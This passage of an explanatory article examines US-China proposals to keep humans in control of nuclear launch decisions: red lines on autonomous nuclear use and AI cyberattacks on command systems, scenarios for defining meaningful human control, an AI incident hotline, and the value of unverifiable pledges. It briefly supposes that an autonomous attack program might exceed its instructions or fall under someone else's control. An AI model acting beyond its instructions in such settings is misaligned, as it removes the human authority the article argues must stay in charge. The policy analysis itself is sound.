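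Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might have only minutes to judge whether the rival government had ordered the attack.

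A red line on cyberattacks fills a gap in the official declarations, which concern each state's own weapons. It is also somewhat easier to police, because a state may notice a foreign program in its own launch system but can't see inside its rival's. The victim still could not tell whether a person had approved the intrusion, or whether the program was there to spy or to destroy. As The Straits Times describes them, both versions of the red line would still allow a human to order the same attack. A ban on all attacks against nuclear command would be simpler and safer, but both militaries may be unwilling to give up the option.

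Jiang also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of automation. They would not need to begin with an abstract definition. Officials could go through a list of cases and record which ones each side considers acceptable:

- A program merges satellite and radar data, and the leader sees only its conclusion.
- A system launches unless an officer vetoes it within sixty seconds.
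- A president approves a response in peacetime, and software carries it out when it detects a matching attack.
- A program recommends one response, and the leader has two minutes to approve it.

If both sides rejected the second and third cases, they would have a definition of authorisation. Their answers to the first and fourth would show how far they were willing to go towards deliberation. The exercise requires no access to anyone's software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. He also warned that without defined limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

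Jiang's proposal for a military hotline for AI incidents may be the weakest. The hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing crisis line works, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. A new line would have the same problem unless Beijing allowed its officers to speak before the leadership had decided.

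### Whether an unverified pledge is worth anything

Critics object that a vague promise nobody can check proves nothing, because a state gives up nothing by making it. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, applies this objection to the Shenzhen declaration, noting that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after the five permanent members of the UN Security Council made the same statement about nuclear war. The new dialogue on nuclear risks has no date, venue or agenda, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

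A little arithmetic shows when the objection is right. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80% chance that a government keeps people in charge of its launch orders. If it does, it will certainly sign a pledge to do so. If it doesn't, it will still sign a vague pledge 95% of the time, because nobody can catch it. After the signature, the chance that people are in charge is:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 81%

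The pledge has given the rival almost no information. But a dishonest government might sign a specific pledge only 40% of the time, because its own engineers would know it was lying and one of them might talk. The probability that a signatory is honest would then rise to about 91%. All these numbers are invented, but the comparison shows that a pledge can be informative without inspectors if signing it falsely is risky. By the same reasoning, a signature is stronger evidence from a government with a free press and an independent legislature than from one that can silence its engineers.

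The Biological Weapons Convention is a stronger example for the critics than the 2022 statement. The Soviet Union signed the Convention, a binding treaty without inspections, in 1972. It then violated both the treaty and the norm by secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. But Soviet leaders believed that biological weapons would be useful and that the Americans were cheating too. Most governments have much less to gain from automatic launch, so fewer would be tempted to cheat. The comparison is more worrying for a pledge on warning software, because a government might want that software as badly as the Soviet Union wanted its biological weapons.

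Defenders of the norm can also reply that it is meant to instruct a country's own designers and officers as well as to persuade rivals, and that the instructions work even if no foreigner believes them. For this to be true, the pledge has to reach those people in a form they can use. A sentence in a defence act does, because the officials who buy software have to read it, but a treasury secretary's remark on television probably doesn't.

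The more serious risk is that a weak promise takes the place of a better one. Leaders who have announced that humans will stay in control may feel they have dealt with the problem, as Clinton did when he told audiences that no Russian missiles were aimed at American children. Kimball welcomed the Shenzhen sentence on nuclear war but told The Korea Times that "we need action on disarmament diplomacy". However, no stronger agreement on automation was close to completion in November 2026, so it is hard to name one that the declarations displaced.

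The United States and China could easily test how firm the Shenzhen understanding is. In 2024, Biden and Xi each published the same sentence on nuclear decisions, which required no change to either country's forces. If Trump and Xi agreed on what Bessent described, their governments could do the same. If either refused, the other would learn that they had understood the conversation differently.
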